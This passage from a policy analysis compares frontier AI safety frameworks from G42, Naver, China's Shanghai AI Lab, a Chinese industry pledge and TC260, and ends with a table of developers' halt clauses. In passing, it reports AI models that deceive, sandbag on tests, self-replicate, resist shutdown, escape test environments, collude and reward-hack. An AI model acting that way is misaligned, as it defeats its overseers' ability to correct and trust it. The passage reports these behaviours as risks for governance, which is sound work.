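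G42 may later add thresholds for autonomous operation in fields such as health care and defence, and for large-scale manipulation of people. It expects to consider near misses, expert advice and changes in industry standards when deciding. The framework does not yet set a threshold for autonomous operation, but G42's announcement of the framework and its October 2025 transparency report both list "autonomous decision-making risks" among those that already have thresholds.

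### G42's security levels

Each threshold triggers Deployment Mitigation Level 2 and Security Mitigation Level 2, both on four-level scales. G42 must have both protections in place before a model reaches the threshold, an earlier deadline than the US developers' usual "before external release". If G42 misses this deadline, it must restrict deployment or pause further development. The SaferAI researchers were unsure whether crossing only the biological threshold is enough to require deployment level 2. It appears to be, because G42 attaches the levels to each threshold separately.

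No threshold triggers level 3 or 4 of either kind. G42 promises only to define a more advanced threshold, requiring stronger protection such as level 3, once a model has crossed one of the current thresholds. The security measures described here come from the company's own summary of its *Frontier AI Safety Framework*.

| Security level | What the security must achieve | Measures in G42's summary | Threshold |
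|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary protection | None; open-source release is possible | None |
| 2 | Theft of weights or sensitive data is "highly unlikely", whether by individuals, criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups | Access controls, red-teaming (simulated attacks by people playing the adversary), adversarial simulations | Biological or cyber |
| 3 | Weights and key algorithmic secrets withstand concerted attempts with support from state programmes | Encryption, access only with several people's approval, zero-trust architecture (checks on every request, including those from inside the network) | None yet |
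| 4 | Weights withstand concerted attempts with support from state programmes | "Maximum security measures" | None yet |

Security level 2 is surprisingly demanding on paper. It calls for protection against all state-sponsored groups, whereas Google's level for weapons and Anthropic's former ASL-3 standard do not cover targeted attacks by states. Resisting the leading state-sponsored groups requires SL4 on RAND's scale.

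The level of security G42 has promised sets a very strong standard, protecting model weights from state-sponsored thieves, but the measures in its summary fall far short of that. Access controls start at RAND's lowest level, and simulated attacks reveal weaknesses without fixing them. The firmer controls, encryption and approval by several people, belong to G42's level 3, which nothing yet triggers, although RAND expects managed encryption keys as early as SL2. G42 may well encrypt its weights already, but an auditor who confirmed every measure at the promised level would still not know whether the weights were safe from a state-sponsored thief.

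The SaferAI researchers considered the level 2 outcome clearly defined in words, but they wanted to know what "highly unlikely" means and which techniques the attackers might use.

The levels don't clearly increase in strictness either. Level 2 already includes state-sponsored attackers, and level 4 has almost the same objective as level 3. Level 4 also omits the algorithmic secrets that level 3 protects, so on a literal reading the highest level protects less than the one below it. G42 probably did not intend this, but it will have to clarify how levels 3 and 4 differ before it can attach a new threshold to either.

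Level 1 requires nothing new, but G42 regards open-source release as possible for models at this level. If the tests wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold, G42 could publish it and be unable to apply level 2 afterwards. The company also watches for dangerous abilities after release, but that works only for models it still controls.

### G42's deployment levels

The deployment levels cover products that G42 offers to people outside the company. Level 1 requires no new safeguards. At level 2, "even a determined actor" should not be able to use jailbreaks to get weapons advice reliably or to automate powerful cyberattacks. For this level, G42's summary lists real-time monitoring, filters on users' prompts, and detection of unusual behaviour.

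An outsider could look for all three, so deployment level 2 is more specific than most of the US provisions that only give examples. Unlike Anthropic, G42 doesn't set a minimum quality for the filters. It also doesn't define "determined" or "reliably", so a jailbreak that works once in twenty attempts might not count.

The outcome for level 2 is also very broad. It covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which G42 has no thresholds, as well as misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit images. It is hard to keep a determined user from ever getting reliable help with fraud, because a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one. G42 will either often fall short of its own standard or apply it loosely, and applying it loosely to fraud could weaken it for weapons too.

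At level 3, G42 adds phased rollouts, regular simulations and adversarial testing, with subject experts where needed. It is odd that G42 lists adversarial testing only at level 3, because it is the obvious way to check whether a determined person can defeat the level 2 filters. For level 4, G42 promises maximum protection but has not yet defined the measures.

### Who checks G42's compliance

When G42 announced the framework, it put a governance board in charge of compliance, led by four of its own officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. By October 2025, G42 described a committee that evaluates and approves frontier and other high-risk uses before deployment. A separate committee also reviews such systems, and G42 requires sign-off before they go live. It had recently set up a repository to record every model it develops, with the risk assessments and tests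 for each. Auditors would find these records useful because the framework sets no pass marks.

G42 promises annual external "governance audits", a name that suggests the auditors focus more on whether the company followed its procedures than on whether a filter or lock works. Anthropic's yearly outside review has a similar limit.

Some protections may also have arrived late. G42 planned to implement the framework in three phases. Governance structures, basic security and definitions of dangerous abilities were due in the first six months, and operational safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring in the next six. If the first phase began on publication, G42 did not expect monitoring for deployment level 2 to be fully running until early 2026. G42's general Responsible AI Policy, which includes the framework among its 23 initiatives, also allows temporary exceptions if a business leader gets prior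 approval. If such exceptions can apply to the framework, its required levels are less binding than the word "must" suggests.

The February 2025 text of G42's framework still seems to be current, as its download page showed no sign of a newer version in May 2026. G42 has since announced a separate assurance framework for the advanced US-made chips in its data centres. It covers who may use the chips and doesn't change G42's commitments for when a model becomes dangerous.

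### Naver's 2024 text

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), which it now calls the beta version, on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit. The framework takes different approaches to two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse includes using an AI system to develop biochemical weapons.

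Naver divides AI systems into three technological levels to determine how often it evaluates them for loss-of-control risk. "Hyperscale" systems, the lowest level, have no set evaluation cycle. Frontier systems, meaning those with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, get an evaluation every three months. Naver will decide on a cycle for future systems once it knows what they can do.

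A frontier system also gets an extra evaluation if its performance rises sixfold before the three months are over. Performance is hard to express as a single number, so Naver suggests using training compute as an indicator. It doesn't specify the baseline. If the baseline is the last quarterly evaluation, then under steady growth the extra evaluation would come before the next quarterly one only if performance grew more than sixfold a quarter, or almost 1,300-fold a year. But progress usually comes in jumps, and a new model trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor would trigger the extra evaluation immediately.

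Few frameworks specify a testing interval as clearly as Naver's, though Naver calls the quarterly cycle a "goal". But Naver doesn't say what result would be alarming, and no safeguard depends on the result. The sixfold rise triggers more testing but isn't a capability threshold.

Naver assesses the risk of misuse by whether a system serves a general or a special purpose and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high.

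| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold deployment until Naver has added safety measures |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver's press release explains "special purpose" more clearly than the framework does. The press release's example is a system for developing biochemical materials, which Naver would open only to users with specific qualifications. The framework's example is "biochemical weaponization", a misuse that a company is unlikely to design for. General systems must not give ordinary users access to such special abilities.

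Limiting access to qualified users is a specific measure that an outsider could test by trying to open an account. Naver doesn't have to prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold before restricting access, so even a fairly weak specialised chemistry tool gets protection. But the safeguard depends on whether the need for guardrails is low or high. Naver's teams are supposed to "calculate the probability of risks" together, but the framework gives no method for doing so and no figure that separates low from high.

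The safeguards that Naver describes in most detail have little to do with weapons. The company applies three datasets on sensitive questions and social bias in a Korean setting (SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ) to its HyperCLOVA X language models. In April 2024 it also held a public contest in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas, including cyberattacks, jailbreaking and discrimination. Biological weapons were not a separate category.

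The 2024 text of Naver's framework doesn't commit the company to any security controls on model weights, although the Seoul commitments, which Naver had just signed, call for them. Naver may have such controls anyway, as most large internet companies protect their valuable data.

### Version 2.0 and the move to services

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, starts from the service that a customer uses. Naver gives three reasons for this new starting point. First, it now builds AI into many of its products, including search summaries and a shopping agent, and the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another. Second, its services now combine several models, some from other companies, instead of using a single language model for every request. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

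The first two reasons are good. Reviewing each model separately could miss a failure that arises when one model passes its output to another. Naver cannot retrain or restrict access to someone else's model, but it can filter what its own service accepts and returns.

Naver's new framework sorts risks into nine categories. It covers three groups: users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". For each group, Naver aims to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value, and prevent unjust discrimination. A biological attack would presumably fall under the physical safety of members of society, in the same category as any other physical danger to the public.

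Naver then uses an impact matrix to decide how much protection a service needs. It first separates a "special domain", meaning the areas where the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI, from a general domain that contains everything else. The matrix has four cells:

- Special domain, high impact: Naver conducts an impact assessment before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards.
- Special domain, low impact: Naver sets up safety measures in advance that suit the service and take account of the risks in that domain.
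- General domain, broad scope: Naver sets up safety measures in advance that suit the service, considering that people may use it for many different purposes.
- General domain, narrow scope: Naver sets up safety measures that suit the service, then responds to problems and makes improvements after launch.

Naver labels the first cell high risk, the middle two notable risk and the last low risk. Only the first contains a duty that an outsider could check, which is to carry out an assessment. The other three contain general pledges that differ little in wording. Even in the first cell, Naver doesn't say what result would prevent a launch, whereas the corresponding cell of the 2024 matrix ruled out deployment.

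The label also depends more on the field in which people use the service than on the worst harm it could do. Naver places a general service with "a high expected impact" in the notable category. A general chatbot would therefore stay out of the top cell even if its model could help someone start an epidemic, unless the law treated that use as high-impact.

Naver tests whether each service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. It then decides whether the service meets "our safety standards", which the framework does not set out. One of the easiest promises to check is that Naver will give users a clearly recognisable notice where generated content is hard to tell from the real thing and could mislead people.

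Version 2.0 has no capability threshold for catastrophic risk and no control on weights. It also drops the quarterly evaluations, the sixfold trigger and the example of biochemical weapons. A service-centred framework could have kept all of these, since they apply to the underlying models. Without them, it is hard to see which provision would cover a dangerous model that only Naver's researchers use, or one that a thief has copied.

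Naver, by contrast, has strengthened its oversight. In March 2026 it founded an AI Safety Center, which guides the teams that build models and services and is supposed to remain independent of them. Each service goes through a consultation process from planning until after launch, and the board of directors makes the final decisions. Outsiders can more easily see who is responsible for safety at Naver than which safeguards those people must require.

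It is slightly unclear whether the old rules still apply. Naver still hosts the 2024 text, and someone must have edited it after March 2026, because the hosted copy names the AI Safety Center as its manager. Version 2.0 refers to the beta as an earlier stage but doesn't expressly withdraw it. Naver hasn't said that the newer version replaces the quarterly evaluations, though most readers would assume it does.

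### One dangerous model under three texts

Suppose tests show that a new language model gives a beginner real help towards making a biological weapon, and the developer wants to offer the model as a public chatbot.

If a G42 model crosses the biological threshold, the company needs filters, monitoring and anomaly detection strong enough to stop a determined user, and security level 2 for the weights. Both sets of safeguards should be ready before the model reaches the threshold, so if the test results surprise G42, it has already missed the deadline. Crossing the threshold also requires G42 to add a more advanced one to its framework.

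Under Naver's 2024 text, the response depends largely on how the company discovers the problem. The quarterly evaluations look for loss of control, so they might not test biological knowledge. If the misuse assessment finds the danger, Naver would presumably judge the need for guardrails to be high and withhold the chatbot until it had restricted the dangerous abilities. If Naver offered the same model as a specialised tool for biologists, the matrix would rule out deployment. The text does not require Naver to protect the weights in either case.

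Under version 2.0, the chatbot is a general service with a broad scope, so Naver has to set up suitable safety measures before launch and test the service. It might well choose the same filters as G42, but much weaker ones would also comply with the framework. If Naver instead built the model into a service in the special domain, it would have to assess the impact before launch, even though the weights and the risk if they were stolen would be the same.

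The answers to the six questions show how much of each response the developer has fixed in advance.

| Question | G42, February 2025 | Naver, June 2024 | Naver, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which measure? | Filters, monitoring and anomaly detection; access controls and simulated attacks for security | Limits on special-use abilities; nothing for weights | Measures that suit the service; nothing for weights |
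| Which threshold? | Help to someone with introductory biology | None; a judgement that the need for guardrails is high | None; the domain and scope of the service |
| Which attacker? | A determined user; thieves up to state-sponsored groups | Not stated | Not stated |
| What test, and who runs it? | Benchmarks, comparison with experts and laboratory trials, without pass marks; outside audits of governance | Internal assessment, without a pass mark | Internal evaluation against unpublished standards |
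| By when? | Before the model reaches the threshold | Before deployment | Before launch |
| What if it is not met? | Restricted deployment or a pause in development | No deployment | Not stated |

G42's framework would rank in the upper half of the US frameworks for specificity, near Anthropic's. Its deployment measures are about as concrete as Anthropic's, and it gives more detail on the outcome its weight security must achieve, though its summary lists few controls for the security level G42 has promised. Naver's 2024 framework would rank lower, since it has one named measure and a firm rule about deployment. For severe risks, Naver's version 2.0 makes a general pledge close to Nvidia's.

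### Other developers in the Gulf and South Korea

G42 and Naver are the only companies from their regions on METR's list of published company policies. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Abu Dhabi signatory of the Seoul commitments, still had no framework on the list in late 2025.

METR (2025) links to Samsung's on-device framework in its comparison of policies, but the SaferAI study omits it. On-device AI is hard to include in this kind of comparison because the model must be small enough to run on a phone, which makes extreme abilities less likely, and its weights are stored on the customer's device, where the developer cannot guard them as it would in a data centre.

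METR lists no framework from the Saudi developer Humain or from LG and SK Telecom, two of South Korea's other large AI developers. None of the three signed the Seoul commitments, so they did not promise to publish a framework. Because METR's list began with those commitments, any of the three could have issued safety rules under another name without appearing on it.

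## What do Chinese safety documents require once a risk threshold is reached?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is the Chinese document that most resembles the G42 and US frameworks. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and attaches duties to each zone, but the laboratory is a research institute and no company has to follow its framework. The joint pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 has no capability threshold. The state-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, matches safeguards to grades of risk, but it is also voluntary, and the grades depend partly on where and how widely people use a system. As of late 2025, Chinese developers had published almost nothing comparable of their own.

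### The Shanghai framework's lines and zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote version 1.0 in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks into four kinds according to their source:

- misuse, in which outsiders use a model to do harm;
- loss of control, in which a model tends to undermine human control;
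- accidents, in which operators or models make mistakes in safety-critical infrastructure;
- systemic risks, in which society's institutions don't fit the technology that people are using.

The lab works out how a danger could become real by looking at three things together: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. It calls this E-T-C analysis. Suppose a model's enabling capability is finding the mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. If the threat source is a small group that wants a weapon, and the environment is a public chatbot without identity checks, the risk is serious. The same model poses much less risk on a closed hospital network whose users the developer has vetted. OpenAI and Google set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, and consider the setting later, when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

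Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, applies the lab's framework to existing models. It defines two thresholds, which create three zones. A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome, so crossing it serves as an early warning.

| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
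|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen mitigations and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risks are adequately reduced |

These definitions require more of a developer whose model enters the yellow zone, but they don't specify the measures. "Controlled deployment" could mean selling only to vetted customers, releasing the model in stages or limiting how many queries each user can make. None of the three definitions mentions the security of model weights. On the six questions, the zones are fairly strong on thresholds and consequences, and they take the attacker into account through the threat source, but they contain only a general pledge on measures.

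The Shanghai framework still has the advantage of setting two thresholds from the start. A developer that followed it would at least know in advance that a stricter duty comes next, and roughly what it would be. G42 has only one threshold for each danger, and OpenAI has two but names no safeguards for the upper one.

The framework is not binding, because neither the lab nor Concordia AI can make DeepSeek or Alibaba restrict a model. The lab has used it mainly to test other organisations' models, so a developer whose model the lab places in the yellow zone can ignore the result.

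### Where the tested models fell

For the 2025 report, the lab tested 18 models available by 10 July of that year. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others from Meta, Mistral AI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the 18 models crossed a red line. A second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 February 2026, extended the tests in five of the seven areas.

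| Area | What the lab tested in 2025 | Zone in 2025 | What the 2026 report added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles; complete attacks without human help | Green for all | 17 complex scenarios, for 32 test environments in total |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge; finding errors in laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most | Nothing new |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Yellow for most | Ten newer models |
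| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Effects of contaminated training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the set goal while secretly pursuing another | Green for all | Agents that change as they collect memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying weights, code and running environment to other machines | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Copying under constant threat of termination |
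| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone | Nothing new |

Persuasion is the only area in which the lab placed most models firmly in the yellow zone, which by its own definitions requires controlled deployment. Of the 18 models, 13 were open-weight and five were proprietary. "Most" means at least ten, so anyone could already download at least five of the models in the yellow zone.

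The lab's biology and chemistry tests were as inconclusive as Anthropic's. The lab concluded that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. That is a reasonable position for a tester, but it leaves open what a developer should do in the meantime. The 2026 report updated every area except this one and collusion, so there was no new test in the area where the lab was least sure of its 2025 result and which matters most in the US frameworks.

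The lab also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models. It couldn't assign a zone for collusion, because that risk depends on how many agents interact in a society as well as on what one model can do. None of the seven areas covers accidents, the third of the framework's four kinds of risk.

The 2026 report covers 13 models, eight of them from the Chinese companies Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. Its summary table describes each experiment but, unlike the table in the 2025 report, doesn't list zones. To tell whether a model has moved from the green zone to the yellow, readers have to piece together separate findings, such as that recent reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier generations.

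Liu and colleagues found that models quickly solved easy and medium hacking puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors.

That finding, from January 2026, was soon out of date. By August, Concordia AI was reporting in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A green result from 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the models that Chinese companies were releasing in late 2026.

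### The mitigations that the lab tried

Liu and colleagues also introduced and tested ways to reduce the risks. These are the closest to named measures in the two reports, but the lab presents them as research, not as requirements for any zone.

- For cyber offence, they set AI "red teams" to attack a system and "blue teams" to repair it, in repeated rounds. This made the repair of security flaws more successful.
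- For persuasion, extra training reduced scores for how far opinions shifted by up to 62.36 percent, without harming the models' general abilities.
- For deception, they found that contaminating just 1 to 5 percent of the training data could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty, but only marginally.
- For agents that pick up unsafe habits from their own memories and tools, safety reminders and instructions in the prompt gave "only superficial protection".

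The two most successful methods protect the target of an attack but don't change the attacking model. Repairing a server makes it harder to break into, but doesn't stop a model from helping someone break into another server. The persuasion training seems to work similarly. The lab measured how well models persuade other models, and it describes the training as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that the training makes a model harder to persuade. That wouldn't protect a person talking to a manipulative chatbot.

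None of the methods protects model weights or resembles the filters and account checks that Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 rely on. This work gives developers some promising ideas about what "strengthened mitigations" could mean in practice, and a useful warning against relying on prompts, but not a list of safeguards to install.

### The December 2024 commitments

The 17 companies signed their pledge, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, through an industry body, the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). Applying the six questions to the pledge's six clauses gives the following results.

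| Clause | Which measure? | Which threshold? | Which attacker? | What test? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | A safety leader and specialised teams | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which each company sets | None | None | Throughout development and deployment |
| 2. Model testing | Red-teaming by experts | None | None | The red-teaming itself, without a pass mark | Before release or update |
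| 3. Data security | Encryption and access controls for operational data; detection of poisoned training data | None | People without authorisation; data poisoners | None | Not stated |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, an emergency plan | None | None | Regular penetration tests, without a pass mark | Not stated |
| 5. Transparency | Public information on abilities, limits and risks | None | None | None | Not stated |
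| 6. Frontier research | Studies of risks in agents and robots, with public findings | None | None | None | Not stated |

In every row, the answer to the sixth question is that nothing happens if a company falls short. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but name no one to carry it out.

Several of these promises are specific enough to check. An outsider could find out whether a company has a safety leader, publishes its models' limitations and hires people to attack its systems. Clause 2 also sets a firm deadline. The Chinese pledge is more specific than Nvidia's framework or the later version of Naver's, which contain little that anyone could check.

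The concrete promises mostly concern ordinary product safety. Under clause 2, companies give priority to testing in industry, education, health care, finance and law. Weapons and cyberattacks don't appear anywhere in the text. Clause 3 has the firmest security wording, but the encryption it describes is for operational data, to protect business secrets, users' privacy and the files they upload. On a generous reading, business secrets could include model weights, but the Seoul commitments, which three of the same companies also signed, mention unreleased model weights directly. Clause 4 probably protects the weights more in practice, since companies promise to test the infrastructure a thief would have to get through.

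The baselines in clause 1 come closest to a capability threshold. A company could define one as the point at which a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and then tie safeguards to it, but it could also define one as an acceptable rate of offensive answers. Signatories don't promise to publish their baselines or to take any specific action when a model exceeds them, beyond having "processes and measures" for dealing with risks. The same clause includes only a general pledge of "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases, where Chinese developers most need specific commitments.

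AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments and treats it as one of several signs that Chinese developers are adapting practices from abroad. Shortly after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, wrote that it hoped more Chinese firms would join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and so help prepare for a global industry consensus.

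The Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul text on organisation, testing and transparency, but it lacks the defining elements of a frontier framework. Unlike the Seoul text, it has no thresholds for intolerable risk, no duty to publish a framework and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. A company could find in its tests that a model was dangerous, disclose this in the model's documentation and still release it without breaking any of its six promises.

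Carnegie's hope came partly true when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, but companies signed on faster than they produced frameworks.

A revised text, which Chinese research institutes launched in Shanghai in July 2025, moves somewhat closer to the Western pledges. The sixth clause now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios, and a new seventh clause covers international cooperation. The revision still sets no threshold and does not define "high-risk scenarios". It also does not extend the encryption in clause 3 to model weights, although this would have taken only a small change to the wording.

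### The state-backed governance framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a "declaration" of goals and principles. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, was more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that it introduced principles for grading risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said its core was matching particular risks with technical countermeasures. TC260 also called for a national system of AI safety assessment. Carnegie thought such a system would be critical for making frontier AI safer in China without heavy regulation, but cautioned that the science of measuring these risks is still immature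 everywhere.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026, grades risks by the setting in which people use an AI system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It then matches countermeasures to the grade. This resembles an if-then commitment, since a higher grade calls for more protection.

The stronger measures have a different trigger, though, and only one of its three criteria concerns what the system can do. This approach suits a medical chatbot with millions of users, which can cause harm even with modest abilities. It works less well for a powerful new model that only the developer's own researchers have used. Such a model has hardly any scale and no public setting, but its weights may be the ones a thief would most want. Naver's second framework has the same weakness, for much the same reason.

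For the most extreme risks, TC260's principles state aims more than measures. The committee calls for prompt action against risks to human survival, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. It also wants to "actively study" common rules for catastrophic risks, which implies that China doesn't yet have them.

TC260's list of risks, by contrast, is detailed and up to date. It includes the theft of model weights through flaws in chips, computing platforms and networks. TC260 also warns that users can weaken or remove an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. A separate box describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. Anthropic,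 Google and OpenAI write about the same dangers, in several cases with the same examples.

The framework isn't law. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that companies don't have to comply, but regulators can use the text as a yardstick when they supervise a company. Customers may also trust a company more if it follows the guidance, he said. That could give TC260's wording more force than the industry pledge has. A developer that ignores TC260's framework may have to explain itself to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which guided the drafting, whereas the Shanghai zones come from a research institute.

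In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of evaluation: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Few US frameworks provide for anything like regulator spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centres, acknowledged in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing of safety guardrails and needs it soon. For now, companies presumably do most of the evaluation themselves.

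In September 2025, TC260 also published an emergency practice guide to help organisations classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. The guide's grades also apply only after an incident has occurred.

### A dangerous model under the Chinese texts

The example model from the comparison of G42 and Naver gives a beginner real help towards a biological weapon, and its developer wants to offer it as a public chatbot.

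A beginner getting biological knowledge from a chatbot is the kind of scenario that a yellow line describes in the Shanghai framework. The developer should then strengthen its mitigations and control the deployment, or stop altogether if the model has crossed the red line. It would have to choose its own filters and security for the model weights.

A signatory of the December 2024 pledge would have to let experts attack the model before release. They might well find the problem, although biology isn't among the fields that the pledge singles out for testing. The company would then follow its own process for managing risks. It would have to give the public some information about those risks, but it wouldn't have to delay the release.

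The public launch matters a great deal under TC260's approach because it increases the scale of use. TC260 would probably call for stronger measures for a popular chatbot than for the same model in a small pilot. But one user in a pilot of a few hundred could still get the instructions, so scale is a poor guide to this danger.

### What the companies have published

Chinese developers do not appear to have filled these gaps with frameworks of their own. None of the twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list is Chinese. That list may have missed companies outside the Seoul commitments, but a table from the previous month, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), partly makes up for this. The table lists a framework with a version or date for each of five Western developers, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) or Alibaba's cloud business.

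The nine best-known developers have made rather different promises:

- **Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI** signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge, so they are the only three of the nine that had promised to publish a framework.
- **DeepSeek** signed only the Chinese pledge. In July 2025 it and other large signatories disclosed how they had carried it out. Concordia AI's newsletter has since covered the company's work against reward hacking, in which a model cheats on the way its trainers score it. That is a useful safety measure, but not one that depends on a threshold.
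- **Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu** also signed only the Chinese pledge. Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen3-Max, its flagship model in the lab's 2026 tests, to itself, so the lack of a public commitment on weight security matters more in its case than for a company that gives everything away.
- **ByteDance** is on the list of signatories through Volcano Engine, its cloud company. Whether the pledge covers the rest of the group is unclear. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, the kind of body that clause 1 calls for.
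- **Moonshot** signed neither text. Yet later that month Concordia AI reported that its Kimi models had new curbs on cyber offence.

Moonshot's case shows that a company can add safeguards without having promised any. Z.ai is a clearer example. In August 2026, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model could find security flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

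Z.ai came very close to what a framework would prescribe when it identified a dangerous ability and restricted the release because of it. It also used the model for defence, through a programme that lets open-source maintainers scan their code for bugs with a GLM model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on US models blocked its requests. Strict filters can also hinder defenders, so Z.ai had some reason to want its model to be widely available.

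Z.ai also acknowledged that it can't control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. A delay gives defenders time to repair the flaws that the model can find, but it doesn't make the model itself safer. A written threshold would have to state the conditions for release, for example that the maintainers of the most important programs have had 90 days to fix what the model found. Without such a threshold, outsiders can see that Z.ai was careful with GLM-5.3 but have little basis for predicting what it will do with the next model.

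## When must a developer stop training or releasing a model?

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 although no written rule required it to. Most US frameworks, and G42's, contain a rule for stopping. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment, Meta and OpenAI promise to stop development at their highest thresholds, and Amazon promises only to withhold the model from customers. Anthropic had the most detailed duty to pause until February 2026, when it made the duty depend on what its competitors do. The clearest test so far of OpenAI's rule came in August 2026, when the company thought that Astra might have reached the threshold for a halt and stopped some, but not all, of its work on the model.

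### The wording of the clauses

A complete halt condition specifies what triggers it, which activities stop, who decides, which exceptions apply and what allows work to resume. In the table, quotation marks show a document's own words and the rest is paraphrase. The clauses for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Magic (a US developer of coding models) come from METR's collection and are given as of December 2025.

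| Document | Trigger | Operative words | What stops | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot provide, even in interim form | "we will de-deploy the model"; "we will pause training" | Release; training of equally capable models | The ASL-3 standard is in place |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model that automates AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Development and deployment | A strong safety argument, parity with careful rivals, or the loss of the lead |
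| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), High | A High capability | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" | Release | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, Critical | A Critical capability | "halt further development" | Development | OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Google, version 3.0 | A critical capability level | Risk is acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions hold | Development or deployment, by implication | Google judges the risk acceptable |
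| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | "we will pause development and deployment" | Both | Mitigation practices catch up with the risk |
| Meta, critical risk | The model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "we will stop development" | Development | Meta finds adequate mitigations, or reassesses the risk |
| Meta, high risk | Significant help towards such a scenario | "Do not release" | Release | Mitigations bring the risk down to moderate |
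| Amazon | A critical capability that Amazon's safeguards don't contain | "we will not deploy the model" | Release | Additional safeguards are in place |
| G42 (February 2025), deployment | G42 cannot reach the required deployment level | "deployment must be restricted" | Some or all deployment | Not stated |
| G42, security | G42 cannot reach the required security level | "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" | Development | Not stated |
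| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 restricted queries or more | "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" | Release | A score within the limit |
| Magic | Models pass a coding benchmark before Magic has tests for dangerous abilities | "we will halt further model development" | Development | The tests are ready |
| Nvidia | "when necessary" | "mechanisms to pause development" | Development | Not stated |
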